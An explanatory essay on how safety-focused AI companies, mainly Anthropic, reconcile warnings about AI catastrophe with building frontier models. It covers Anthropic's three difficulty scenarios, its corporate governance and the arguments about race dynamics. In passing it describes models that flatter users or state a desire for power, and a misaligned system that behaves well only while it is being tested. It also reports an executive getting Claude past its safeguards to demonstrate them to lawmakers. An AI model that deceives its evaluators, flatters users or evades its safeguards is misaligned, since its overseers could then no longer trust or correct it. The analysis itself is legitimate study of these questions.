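# How safety-focused AI companies argue both that AI is dangerous and that they should build it

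## Why a safety-focused AI company makes two claims at once

A safety-focused AI company builds leading AI models and gives reducing the risks of AI as a main reason for its existence. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is the clearest case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started from similar worries in 2015, and a smaller company founded in 2024 named itself Safe Superintelligence. People who run such companies warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, perhaps in human extinction, but they also hold that they should build it. These two claims don't strictly contradict each other, though many people think they do. They fit together only if the danger is of a particular kind, and much of the argument about these companies is over whether it is.

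### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such models as "general-purpose systems capable of performing a wide range of tasks", as opposed to programs that only play chess or only read X-rays. Newer models surpass older ones, so a company that wants to study frontier models has to keep making new ones or get access to somebody else's.

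Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's main early statement of its strategy, uses chess to illustrate why this is difficult. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Similarly, if an AI system is much more competent than the people who check its work, and its goals conflict with theirs, they may not notice the conflict until it has caused harm.

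Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Mass unemployment or a wave of fraud would be bad but not existential. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because someone with a p(doom) of 10% may think the technology is fairly safe, or may think it is deadly but expect people to handle it well.

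### A floor and a ceiling

The case for a safety-focused developer depends on AI being dangerous enough that it matters who builds it. If AI will turn out fine regardless, a cautious company is just one more competitor. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard safety will prove and conceded that the stakes of its own work are "much lower" in the easy one.

The argument for building AI also requires that the risk not be too high. If nobody can make very advanced AI safe, care doesn't help, and careful people shouldn't build it either. Anthropic concedes this too, writing that in its worst scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

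A safety-focused AI company can claim both that AI is dangerous and that the company should build it because the claims concern different risks. The first concerns the risk when developers take no special care, and the second concerns the risk that remains after careful developers have done what they can. The argument therefore doesn't need the danger to fall in a narrow range that happens to suit the company. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that careless development has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and careful development a 2% chance. A person can believe both figures and sensibly want the careful developers in charge. The company has to defend the gap between the figures and its own ability to deliver the lower one.

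Even then, 2% may be far too much. Few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-fifty chance of crashing, and the risk from AI also falls on people who never agreed to take it. Setting the ceiling is partly a moral question about who may accept such a risk on whose behalf. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all launched without specifying a number for either bound.

The most risk a company can justify also depends on what other developers do. If rivals will build the technology anyway, a company can argue that the right comparison is between a race that includes a careful developer and one that doesn't. This counterfactual argument is powerful, maybe too powerful, because it can justify taking part at a level of risk that the company would never accept if it were the only developer.

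Anthropic gave two reasons why a group worried about AI should build frontier models instead of studying other people's: the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. It called the need for safety research on frontier systems "a major reason" for its existence. If that is right, the research requires the kind of models the company warns about, and the money to pay for them.

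### The same argument at three foundings

The pattern is older than Anthropic. In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described its development as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a system was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through malice.

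In his follow-up, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain checkpoint, the law might confine development to computers with no network connection and require a human to approve each round of self-improvement. Groups that complied would get generous research funding. Altman wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which assumes that some developers are good and should move faster. He thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and others for reading drafts, singling him out with "especially Dario".

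Altman also made both claims in one sentence. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reported his remark at a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Altman may have been half joking. In the same interview he said that as president he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

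By then he was planning a laboratory. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, a message from 24 June 2015, Altman proposed a mission "to create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". The public launch announcement that December, OpenAI (2015), was cooler in tone and didn't mention extinction. OpenAI's founders wrote that human-level AI could bring benefits and damage that were equally hard to imagine, so it would be important to have "a leading research institution" able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They hoped OpenAI would become that institution. The word "leading" matters because an institution at the back of the field would have no such influence over the outcome.

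OpenAI was set up as a non-profit to protect against self-interest. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders promised to share any patents and encourage their researchers to publish. The launch-day press release, as copied in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website reads only "as possible".

Within weeks, a competitor turned the safety argument against OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, told Musk in an early 2016 email that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might "increase the risk to the world". Internal Tech Emails also published this email. Hassabis pointed to an essay on openness. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had summarized its argument that publishing everything helps the unscrupulous if safe AI is harder to build than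 unsafe AI. Hassabis was building AI himself, so he objected to how OpenAI planned to build it. Musk later founded a rival, xAI, and Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity while racing each other to build it.

Anthropic came out of OpenAI in early 2021. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

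In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and gave its goal as research toward "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which it would then deploy for people's benefit. The announcement does not mention catastrophe, and it uses "safety" to mean that people can steer, interpret and rely on the systems. Two years later, *Core views* opened by saying that the founders believed AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident it would go well. They presumably already held that view in 2021, but a reader of the announcement could have missed it.

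Sutskever also left OpenAI, and in June 2024 he started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. The company promised "one goal and one product", with no distraction from "product cycles" and a business model that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. People usually take this as a promise to sell nothing before reaching the goal, which is the natural reading, though the founders never wrote it outright. They did write that they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", but they gave no way to measure whether it was ahead.

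OpenAI's founders tried to keep money from changing their mission by not taking investors. Safe Superintelligence's founders took investors but tried to protect their mission by not selling early products. Anthropic took investors and eventually customers, which exposes it to the most financial pressure of the three but also gives it the most chance to influence the industry.

### Who needs to hear which claim

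A safety-focused AI company has to win over several groups, and they don't all need to hear the same claims. Recruits need to believe that AI is dangerous, which makes the job important, and that taking the job won't add to the danger. OpenAI's founders hoped their goal was "what matters most to the best in the field", and Safe Superintelligence offered engineers the chance to do their life's work. Donors give mainly because of the danger, since a philanthropist has little reason to subsidize a safe and profitable industry.

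Investors need to believe that the company can manage the risk and that no government will shut the business down. Some may also care about the mission. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, has long funded work on existential risk. But an American company selling shares to the public also has to disclose what could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still found the filing muted. He thinks the company wants a big mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

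Customers mostly want a product that works, and words such as "reliable" and "steerable" suit them as well as they suit safety researchers. Lawmakers need to hear both that AI is dangerous enough to justify rules and that the careful companies are trustworthy enough for those rules to let them carry on. Altman made an early version of that argument when he spoke of good guys and bad guys. A company can emphasize different things to different people without lying, as long as it gives them all the same estimate of the danger.

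### A legal form for both claims

Anthropic has written both claims into its legal structure. Like OpenAI now, it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a benefit to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives that benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The word "responsible" implies that AI is dangerous, while the phrase as a whole treats developing it as the public benefit. A board that concluded nobody should develop advanced AI could perhaps defend stopping as the responsible course, but that would be a strained reading of the charter's purpose.

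The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs Anthropic, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard protects a board that gives up profit for safety about as well as one that makes the opposite choice.

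Enforcement is weak. The company must report its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but the board chooses the standards for measuring it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. At that value, 2% would cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which an investment fund could easily meet. People who own no shares cannot sue over the balance, however much the company's conduct affects them.

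Anthropic added another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance and generally elect a majority of the board. It is unclear how firm that majority is. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust directly elects three of seven directors and that the seventh, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

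The companies and their defenders argue that a careful developer lowers the total risk from AI. Some critics share the alarm and say that anyone who believes the warnings should stop building. Others doubt the danger and think the warnings mainly serve the companies' business interests. The three groups disagree on whether any evidence could disprove the companies' position, whether the companies have kept to the stopping points they promised, whether a careful company restrains its rivals or speeds them up, and whether the companies describe the risk differently depending on the audience and the money involved.

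## Anthropic's 2023 statement: three scenarios and a plan for each

Anthropic published *Core views* on 8 March 2023, just over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then the company had followed the motto "show, don't tell" and mostly published research papers. *Core views* explains why Anthropic exists, starting from a forecast about AI progress and concluding that there needs to be a company that both builds large models and puts safety first.

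### From a forecast to a company

Anthropic predicted that AI would probably keep improving fast. In 2019 several of its future founders developed scaling laws, formulas for how much better a model gets as its developers add computing power and data. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, came mostly from using about 250 times more computation, and Anthropic expected the largest models to use another thousand times more within five years. It inferred a "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade. The company admitted that the estimate relied partly on intuition, and its staff disagreed about how much a given increase in computation would improve a model's abilities. Even a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI that soon is a good reason to prepare.

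Anthropic then claimed that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. Such a system might pursue goals that conflict with people's, or make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Fast progress would also disrupt jobs and the balance of power between countries, and competition could push companies or governments to deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Researchers had already seen models flatter their users and state a desire for power. Anthropic warned that fixes for those faults might not work on later ones, since some problems may appear only in systems smart enough to deceive people.

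Anthropic wanted to study these problems by experiment. It thought that people who only theorize will worry about problems that never arise and miss some that do. For example, theorists long feared that neural networks would get stuck in local minima (settings that no small change improves) and fail to learn. The field did not expect adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a network.

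Anthropic conceded that one could imagine doing the useful experiments on small models, but it gave four reasons for thinking that they wouldn't be enough. Some problems may appear only near human level, and some methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow, since the worry is about future models. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need compelling evidence of it, which Anthropic expected to come only from work on large models.

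A footnote in Anthropic's post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says near-human-level systems might be dangerous if, for example, they understand their own situation, make long-term plans or act with a lot of autonomy. Debate is one of the methods that need large models, because it has AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right, and this doesn't help if the systems argue badly.

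The four reasons all support having access to large models, but somebody else's models might do. Anthropic addressed this in a footnote, arguing that interpretability research and further training require more than sending questions to a model, so the company found it "necessary to develop AI systems internally at Anthropic". That is a weak reason to found a company, because a rival or a government could in principle give outside researchers a whole model to work on, and Anthropic didn't explain why that wouldn't be enough. Anthropic made a better argument in the main text, that somebody has to learn how to get new safety research into real systems quickly, and outsiders can't easily practise that.

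Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" between the risk that safety research would speed up dangerous technology and the risk that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and begun releasing it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The company also promised to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards. That promise led to its Responsible Scaling Policy six months later.

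### The three scenarios

Anthropic treated the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. It divided this range into three scenarios and declined to guess which one is correct.

In optimistic scenarios, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and existing techniques are "already largely sufficient for alignment". Anthropic named two such techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model helps supervise its own training by judging answers against written principles. Even in these scenarios, people can misuse AI, and automation or shifts in international power can do damage.

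In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is "a possible or even plausible outcome", and preventing it is possible but takes substantial scientific and engineering effort. At the easier end, researchers make steady progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI. At the harder end, the best hope is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms people can understand.

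In pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, or dictate its values. Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world might focus on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

For all three scenarios, Anthropic's research aimed to develop better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways to tell how safe a system is.

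| Scenario | What it says about the world | What Anthropic would do | What safer training contributes | What better detection contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Present methods nearly suffice | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, perhaps help policymakers with structural risks | Helps developers train beneficial systems | Shows that those systems are safe |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or plausible, but a large effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems | May be what prevents a catastrophe | Makes sure that the remaining risk is low |
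| Pessimistic | Safety is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail and sound the alarm | Its failure is a key sign that the problem is insoluble | Lets Anthropic demonstrate this to others |

Anthropic compared its work on the two goals to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that looks for holes in them. It also does capabilities research, which has no column in the table. This research makes models better at tasks in general, and in the plan it supplies the models that the safety researchers study. Anthropic generally doesn't publish it, to avoid speeding up the field.

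### The clauses that later disputes turn on

Anthropic wrote that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones "up until very powerful AI systems are created". A system with bad goals that can tell when people are testing it has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs to. If its research on supervising models went well, Anthropic expected to produce models that appear aligned even on very hard tests, and it said this could mean either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. On this account, good behaviour, which is most of what a company normally observes about its product, is weak evidence of which of the two we are in. Anthropic thought that telling them apart was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

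Because signs of a bad scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should always act as if it may be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that AI is safe, but how heavy the burden is depends on the words "may" and "sufficient". A company that acts as if it *may* be in a pessimistic scenario can keep building very advanced AI with extra tests, while one that acted as if it *was* in one would, by Anthropic's own account, have to stop. Anthropic also didn't say what evidence would be enough to drop this assumption.

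In a pessimistic world, the failure of safety techniques would be "a key indicator that AI safety is insoluble". That is reasonable, but research can also fail because the researchers had a bad idea or too little time. Anthropic did not say how many failures, or which ones, should change its mind, which is one reason critics ask whether anyone could test its position.

The company thought its picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, but also admitted that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". This admission is candid, but it covers only how fast AI will improve. Anthropic didn't say that people who build AI for a living may also be too quick to judge it safe. That bias would do more damage, since the same people would be deciding which scenario they are in.

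The statement gives no probability for any of the scenarios, and the only probability it gives for anything is 10% for human-level AI within a decade. It also sets no threshold for concluding that Anthropic is in a pessimistic scenario, sets no date for reviewing the question, and names no person or body to decide. "Sound the alarm" could mean publishing a paper or halting the company's own training runs. Some of this vagueness is reasonable in a statement of research strategy, and Anthropic described its plans as "short-term bets" that it would change as it learned more. But in the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would have to act against its main business on ambiguous evidence, and it needs a procedure for doing so.

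Andy Matuschak (2023), an independent software researcher, complained in his notes on *Core views* that it did not discuss incentives. He thought that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim to resist them needed a long justification. He also found no explanation of why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. His notes quote Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, who said that the plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders and that without such trust the company was just another player in an arms race. Matuschak also said, less fairly, that Anthropic's account of the risks ignored "bad people doing bad things". The optimistic scenario lists intentional misuse among the main dangers that remain, although the two headline sources of risk leave it out.

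### How likely is each scenario?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, posted the statement on LessWrong, where many readers already thought AI would probably end badly. One of them asked in the thread how likely the company thought each scenario was, what evidence it had, and how it was preparing for a near-pessimistic world.

Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who works on interpretability, replied that he wouldn't give an official distribution, but he thought views inside the company averaged out to something like "a uniform prior over possibilities", which means spreading belief evenly over the options. He saw no real empirical evidence on the question so far. He said staff ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic but broadly agreed on taking the whole range seriously. He called a chance of about 33% for the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody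 should create a potentially catastrophic system "without very compelling evidence updating us against this".

The 33% comes from a uniform prior, so it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Three scenarios get a third each, but Anthropic also distinguished medium-easy from medium-hard cases and near-pessimistic from fully pessimistic ones. If belief were spread evenly over those five cases, the fully pessimistic one would get 20% and the two pessimistic ones together would get 40%, with no change in the evidence. Olah's figure is best read as meaning that the company didn't know which scenario was likely.

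Olah said that Anthropic's research was then "more invested in optimistic scenarios". He considered work on the easier cases the most efficient use of effort, because it might, say, raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. This work also had to come early, because researchers need simple safety techniques before they can study how those techniques fail. For the most pessimistic scenarios, the first goal was to recognize whether the world is in one. Researchers might catch models trying to deceive people before the models can do it well, or deliberately supervise a weak model badly to see whether it develops bad goals.

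A company can spend its research money where progress is easiest and still follow the rule about assuming that the world may be a bad one, as long as it demands strong evidence before it builds anything that could be catastrophic. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not think existing systems posed "an imminent concern", so by its own account that demand did not yet apply. It is hard to say when the demand starts to apply, and a company needs thresholds to do so.

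Another reader asked whether a dangerous ability such as deception might appear so suddenly that tests on slightly weaker models would miss it. Anthropic's researchers had reported a similar jump in arithmetic, with models getting almost no three-digit additions right and somewhat larger ones getting about 80% right. In Anthropic's LessWrong thread, an employee agreed that abrupt changes were very possible but expected some continuity, since even abrupt changes tended to happen over about a tenfold increase in computation. That would not give much warning, because under the company's forecast of a thousandfold increase in five years, a tenfold increase takes only about twenty months.

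Readers also asked what Anthropic's policy team was doing, since sounding the alarm only works if someone is listening. Jack Clark, who led the team, said he had left policy out because the text was already long. His team briefed officials on how AI systems improve with scale and pushed for better safety measurements. When Clark showed Claude to politicians, he also deliberately got around its safeguards. He recalled in Anthropic's LessWrong thread that, in a presentation for a congressional group, he got Claude to play along with a question about making rabies airborne, to show how weak those safeguards were. This suggests that Anthropic was willing to make its own product look bad to warn officials, though the warning was much milder than telling a government that nobody should build the next model.

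On the EA Forum, readers of Anthropic's statement asked whether the company would stop if OpenAI and DeepMind did, and why it was releasing Claude to the public at all. The statement answers neither question. Anthropic explained why it thought releasing Claude was acceptable by then, but not what the release was for. One reader suggested that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, the company should say so.

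Individual staff have since given their own estimates. The LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* reports that Hatfield-Dodds gave about a 5% chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. The post itself puts the chance at 15% and attributes much of its disagreement with Hatfield-Dodds about Anthropic to this gap. The need for a long pause should, if anything, be more likely than an unsolvable problem, since an unsolvable problem would also call for a pause. The 5% estimate is therefore far more hopeful than an even split across the three scenarios.

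Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment methods, was gloomier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He used a graph by Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of building a steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. He was somewhat sceptical that alignment was as hard as P versus NP but saw little evidence to rule out the Apollo level. He thought models at that time were mostly well aligned, but people could still check their work directly, and he expected the hard problems to begin when people no longer could. Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, agreed in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode". After more than two years of experiments, the company had learned a lot about its models but still did not know which scenario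 it was in.

### What kind of portfolio this is

Anthropic planned to do research that would help in any of the three scenarios rather than bet on one, and called this a "portfolio approach." An investor with a portfolio spreads money over assets that don't all rise and fall together, so one bad investment isn't ruinous. In exchange, the investor usually gives up some chance of a very high return.

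The phrase "portfolio approach" was already in use in AI safety. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) argued that different teams should work from different assumptions about future AI, so that at least some teams would be right even if other research proved useless. This use fits the financial sense well, because if one team studies a kind of system that nobody ever builds, little is wasted beyond that team's time.

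Much of Anthropic's safety research fits the plan too. Interpretability would be useful if alignment turned out to be moderately hard, and it might also reveal that alignment was hopeless. But most of the research depends on having frontier models, so the company builds them whichever scenario it is in.

Unlike an investor who buys a little gold in case of a crash, a company that trains frontier models may add to the risk it is hedging against, by giving its rivals something to beat or by spreading knowledge of how to build such systems. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, strategies that are necessary when alignment is easy can be harmful when it is hard, and in the extreme can cause an existential catastrophe. An investor can lose no more than the stake, but the loss from a failed AI strategy could fall on everyone, and success elsewhere in the portfolio would not make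 up for it.

A critic in Anthropic's LessWrong thread objected that what makes sense in an optimistic world trades off against what makes sense in a pessimistic one. The critic argued that if developers can't predict when dangerous abilities will appear, they should stop making models bigger and first work out how GPT-4's abilities arose from GPT-3's. Anthropic could reply that other companies would not wait. Another reader, looking back in 2026, called the failure to study that transition first a missed opportunity, because newer models improve in ways much harder to pin down than learning to multiply.

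The disagreement is about how likely each scenario is and how much a careful developer would help or harm in it. This example leaves out the optimistic scenario, where Anthropic's work matters least. Suppose that adding a careful developer raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, the size of the gain in Olah's example, but lowers it by *h* points in the pessimistic scenario, because one more competitor makes it harder for the world to stop in time. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, the net effect is 10*p* − *hq*. The developer does good on balance only if *h* is below 10 when the two scenarios are equally likely, or below 5 when the pessimistic one is twice as likely.

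So not knowing which scenario is real doesn't by itself justify building. Anthropic also needs *h* to be small, and it gave no estimate of *h* in 2023. If other companies would race just as hard without Anthropic, *h* may be close to zero, much as a small investor can't move the market. If Anthropic's example and products speed up the race, *h* could be large.

Another reader in Anthropic's LessWrong thread pointed out that errors in these estimates don't cancel out either. If ten groups each misjudge the difficulty of alignment somewhat, the ones that are too optimistic are more likely to start companies and train models. The ones that are too pessimistic stay out, and their caution doesn't slow the others down.

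## The case for building: a careful company lowers the total risk

Whether a careful developer does more good than harm depends on how it changes what everyone else does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that Anthropic influences others for the better. He recalled that before Anthropic existed, people talked about building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He disagreed because he thought the risk depends on who builds AI and how.

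Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer adds and how the developer tests them. The risk that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He accepts that the risk will never be zero but thinks the right choices can make it "very small".

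Amodei also argued that one company's choices can lower the risk from everyone's models. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Talented people prefer to work somewhere responsible, so rivals have to become more responsible to hire them. If the company also publishes what it learns about the dangers, the public can oversee the industry better. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

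The company's standard for success is that the overall risk should be lower than it would be "if we didn't exist". Anthropic also makes this counterfactual argument to its own model. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) admit that the company is in a "peculiar position" but deny that it is contradictory. They call it "a calculated bet": "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground" to others. They think a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and they tell Claude that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. The argument gives no reason to build powerful AI if it is not coming regardless.

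Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, who both helped write the constitution, had already defended the company in their own names. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in early 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Carlsmith, a philosopher who also came from Open Philanthropy, joined that November. They are well informed but not independent of the company or of each other.

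Defenders of building AI draw on five premises: others will build advanced AI anyway; some safety work requires access to the most advanced models; a leading company can influence its rivals and the law; going without AI also has harms; and safe AI is possible. Different defenders rely on different premises.

### Others will build it anyway

Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. Karnofsky rejected this view in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He agreed that if everyone secretly wished to slow down, racing would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong. But he thought too many developers either didn't believe in the danger or didn't mind it. He compared competing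 with them to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which he said doesn't count as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He expected that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would say "This is awesome!" and find it easier to hire people who want to win.

He also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He expected AI progress to slow slightly, mostly because fewer talented people would work on making models more capable. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but thought this way of slowing it would do more harm than good.

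Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the prisoner's dilemma used to describe the situation more accurately. In 2021 the main developers were OpenAI, DeepMind and the new Anthropic, and the people running them were more worried than most of those who joined the race later. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a mass withdrawal would have slowed AI more in the past, though still only moderately, and that safety researchers would have done little with the extra time. Amodei made a similar point about the 2023 proposals for a pause. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he compared studying the alignment risks of 2023 models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That comparison is awkward for Anthropic, which said in 2023 that a main reason for building frontier models was the need to study them.

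So the premise was weaker when Anthropic was founded than it is now. Anthropic may have helped make it stronger, if the company's success drew in some of the competitors who now make stopping look pointless. That wouldn't make the premise false today, and a company that was wrong to enter the race could still do more good by staying in it.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that nobody can stop AI because the recipe is so simple. He wrote that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power. If companies in democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to carry on, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to stop.

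Carlsmith is less sure that the race has to go this way. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the first country has a good reason to rush too, since 50% is better than 60% and it would rather win than lose. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, an increase that winning hardly justifies.

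Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side should do what it expects the other to do, so the belief that others will build AI anyway can be self-fulfilling. A company that repeats this belief in public may be helping to create the situation it uses as an excuse. Carlsmith adds that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the others do, which is Karnofsky's point. The disagreement is therefore about how many leading developers would slow down if the others did. Karnofsky said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China secretly wanted to slow down. Amodei's call in autumn 2026 for a coordinated slowdown makes sense only if enough of them could be persuaded to agree.

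### What a frontier company can do that others can't

Anthropic's 2023 argument for building frontier models was mainly that researchers need them. Karnofsky put more weight on what a competitive company can get other companies to do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the most exciting part of his job was taking a measure that reduces risk, finding all the ways it breaks, and making it so cheap that rivals have little reason to refuse it. His example was Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had to work to make them function at all, and even harder to make them practical.

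Karnofsky modelled this on Open Philanthropy's campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners had more success asking food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs than activists had in earlier attempts to turn people vegan or get factory farming banned. He put compliance with the pledges at perhaps half or more, and said they worked because they cost the companies little. He said that people who use this approach must accept that they are making the situation better without making it good. He also saw no way to make the risk from AI low without government policy.

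A leading company may have some influence over that policy too. Karnofsky thought politicians listen to companies because they want to know how a rule will affect the economy, although they see non-profits as more neutral. He also thought voluntary measures could serve as prototypes for later laws. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith lists similar things a frontier company is well placed to do, including publishing demonstrations of frightening behaviour by models, arguing for regulation and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time and in the right way". But he is wary of expecting Anthropic to do these things at a crippling cost to its business. That leaves out some of the most important cases, because a company's warning is most convincing when it hurts the company's business.

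Wiblin raised the problem of the weakest link. Several companies might copy Anthropic's methods, and the most reckless one could still cause the catastrophe. Karnofsky answered that a small minority seldom gets to destroy everything, much as criminals ignore the rules that bind the police and still don't bring down civilization. If the most powerful and widely used AI systems are reasonably safe, they can help to find and stop the bad ones. He admitted that this works only if the irresponsible developers are behind. His argument is therefore a reason for careful companies to stay ahead, and in a race that means moving fast. (How rivals have in fact responded to Anthropic is a matter of evidence, and the evidence is mixed.)

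Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He notes that this thought experiment can be misleading, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Some might be working for governments or non-profits, and some might be making OpenAI more careful.

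### The costs of going without, and whether safe AI is possible

Amodei also thinks that abstaining would do harm even if no rival built AI instead. In his September essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On this view, each year of delay means that people die of diseases AI could have cured. He wrote that not building AI either denies people these benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers.

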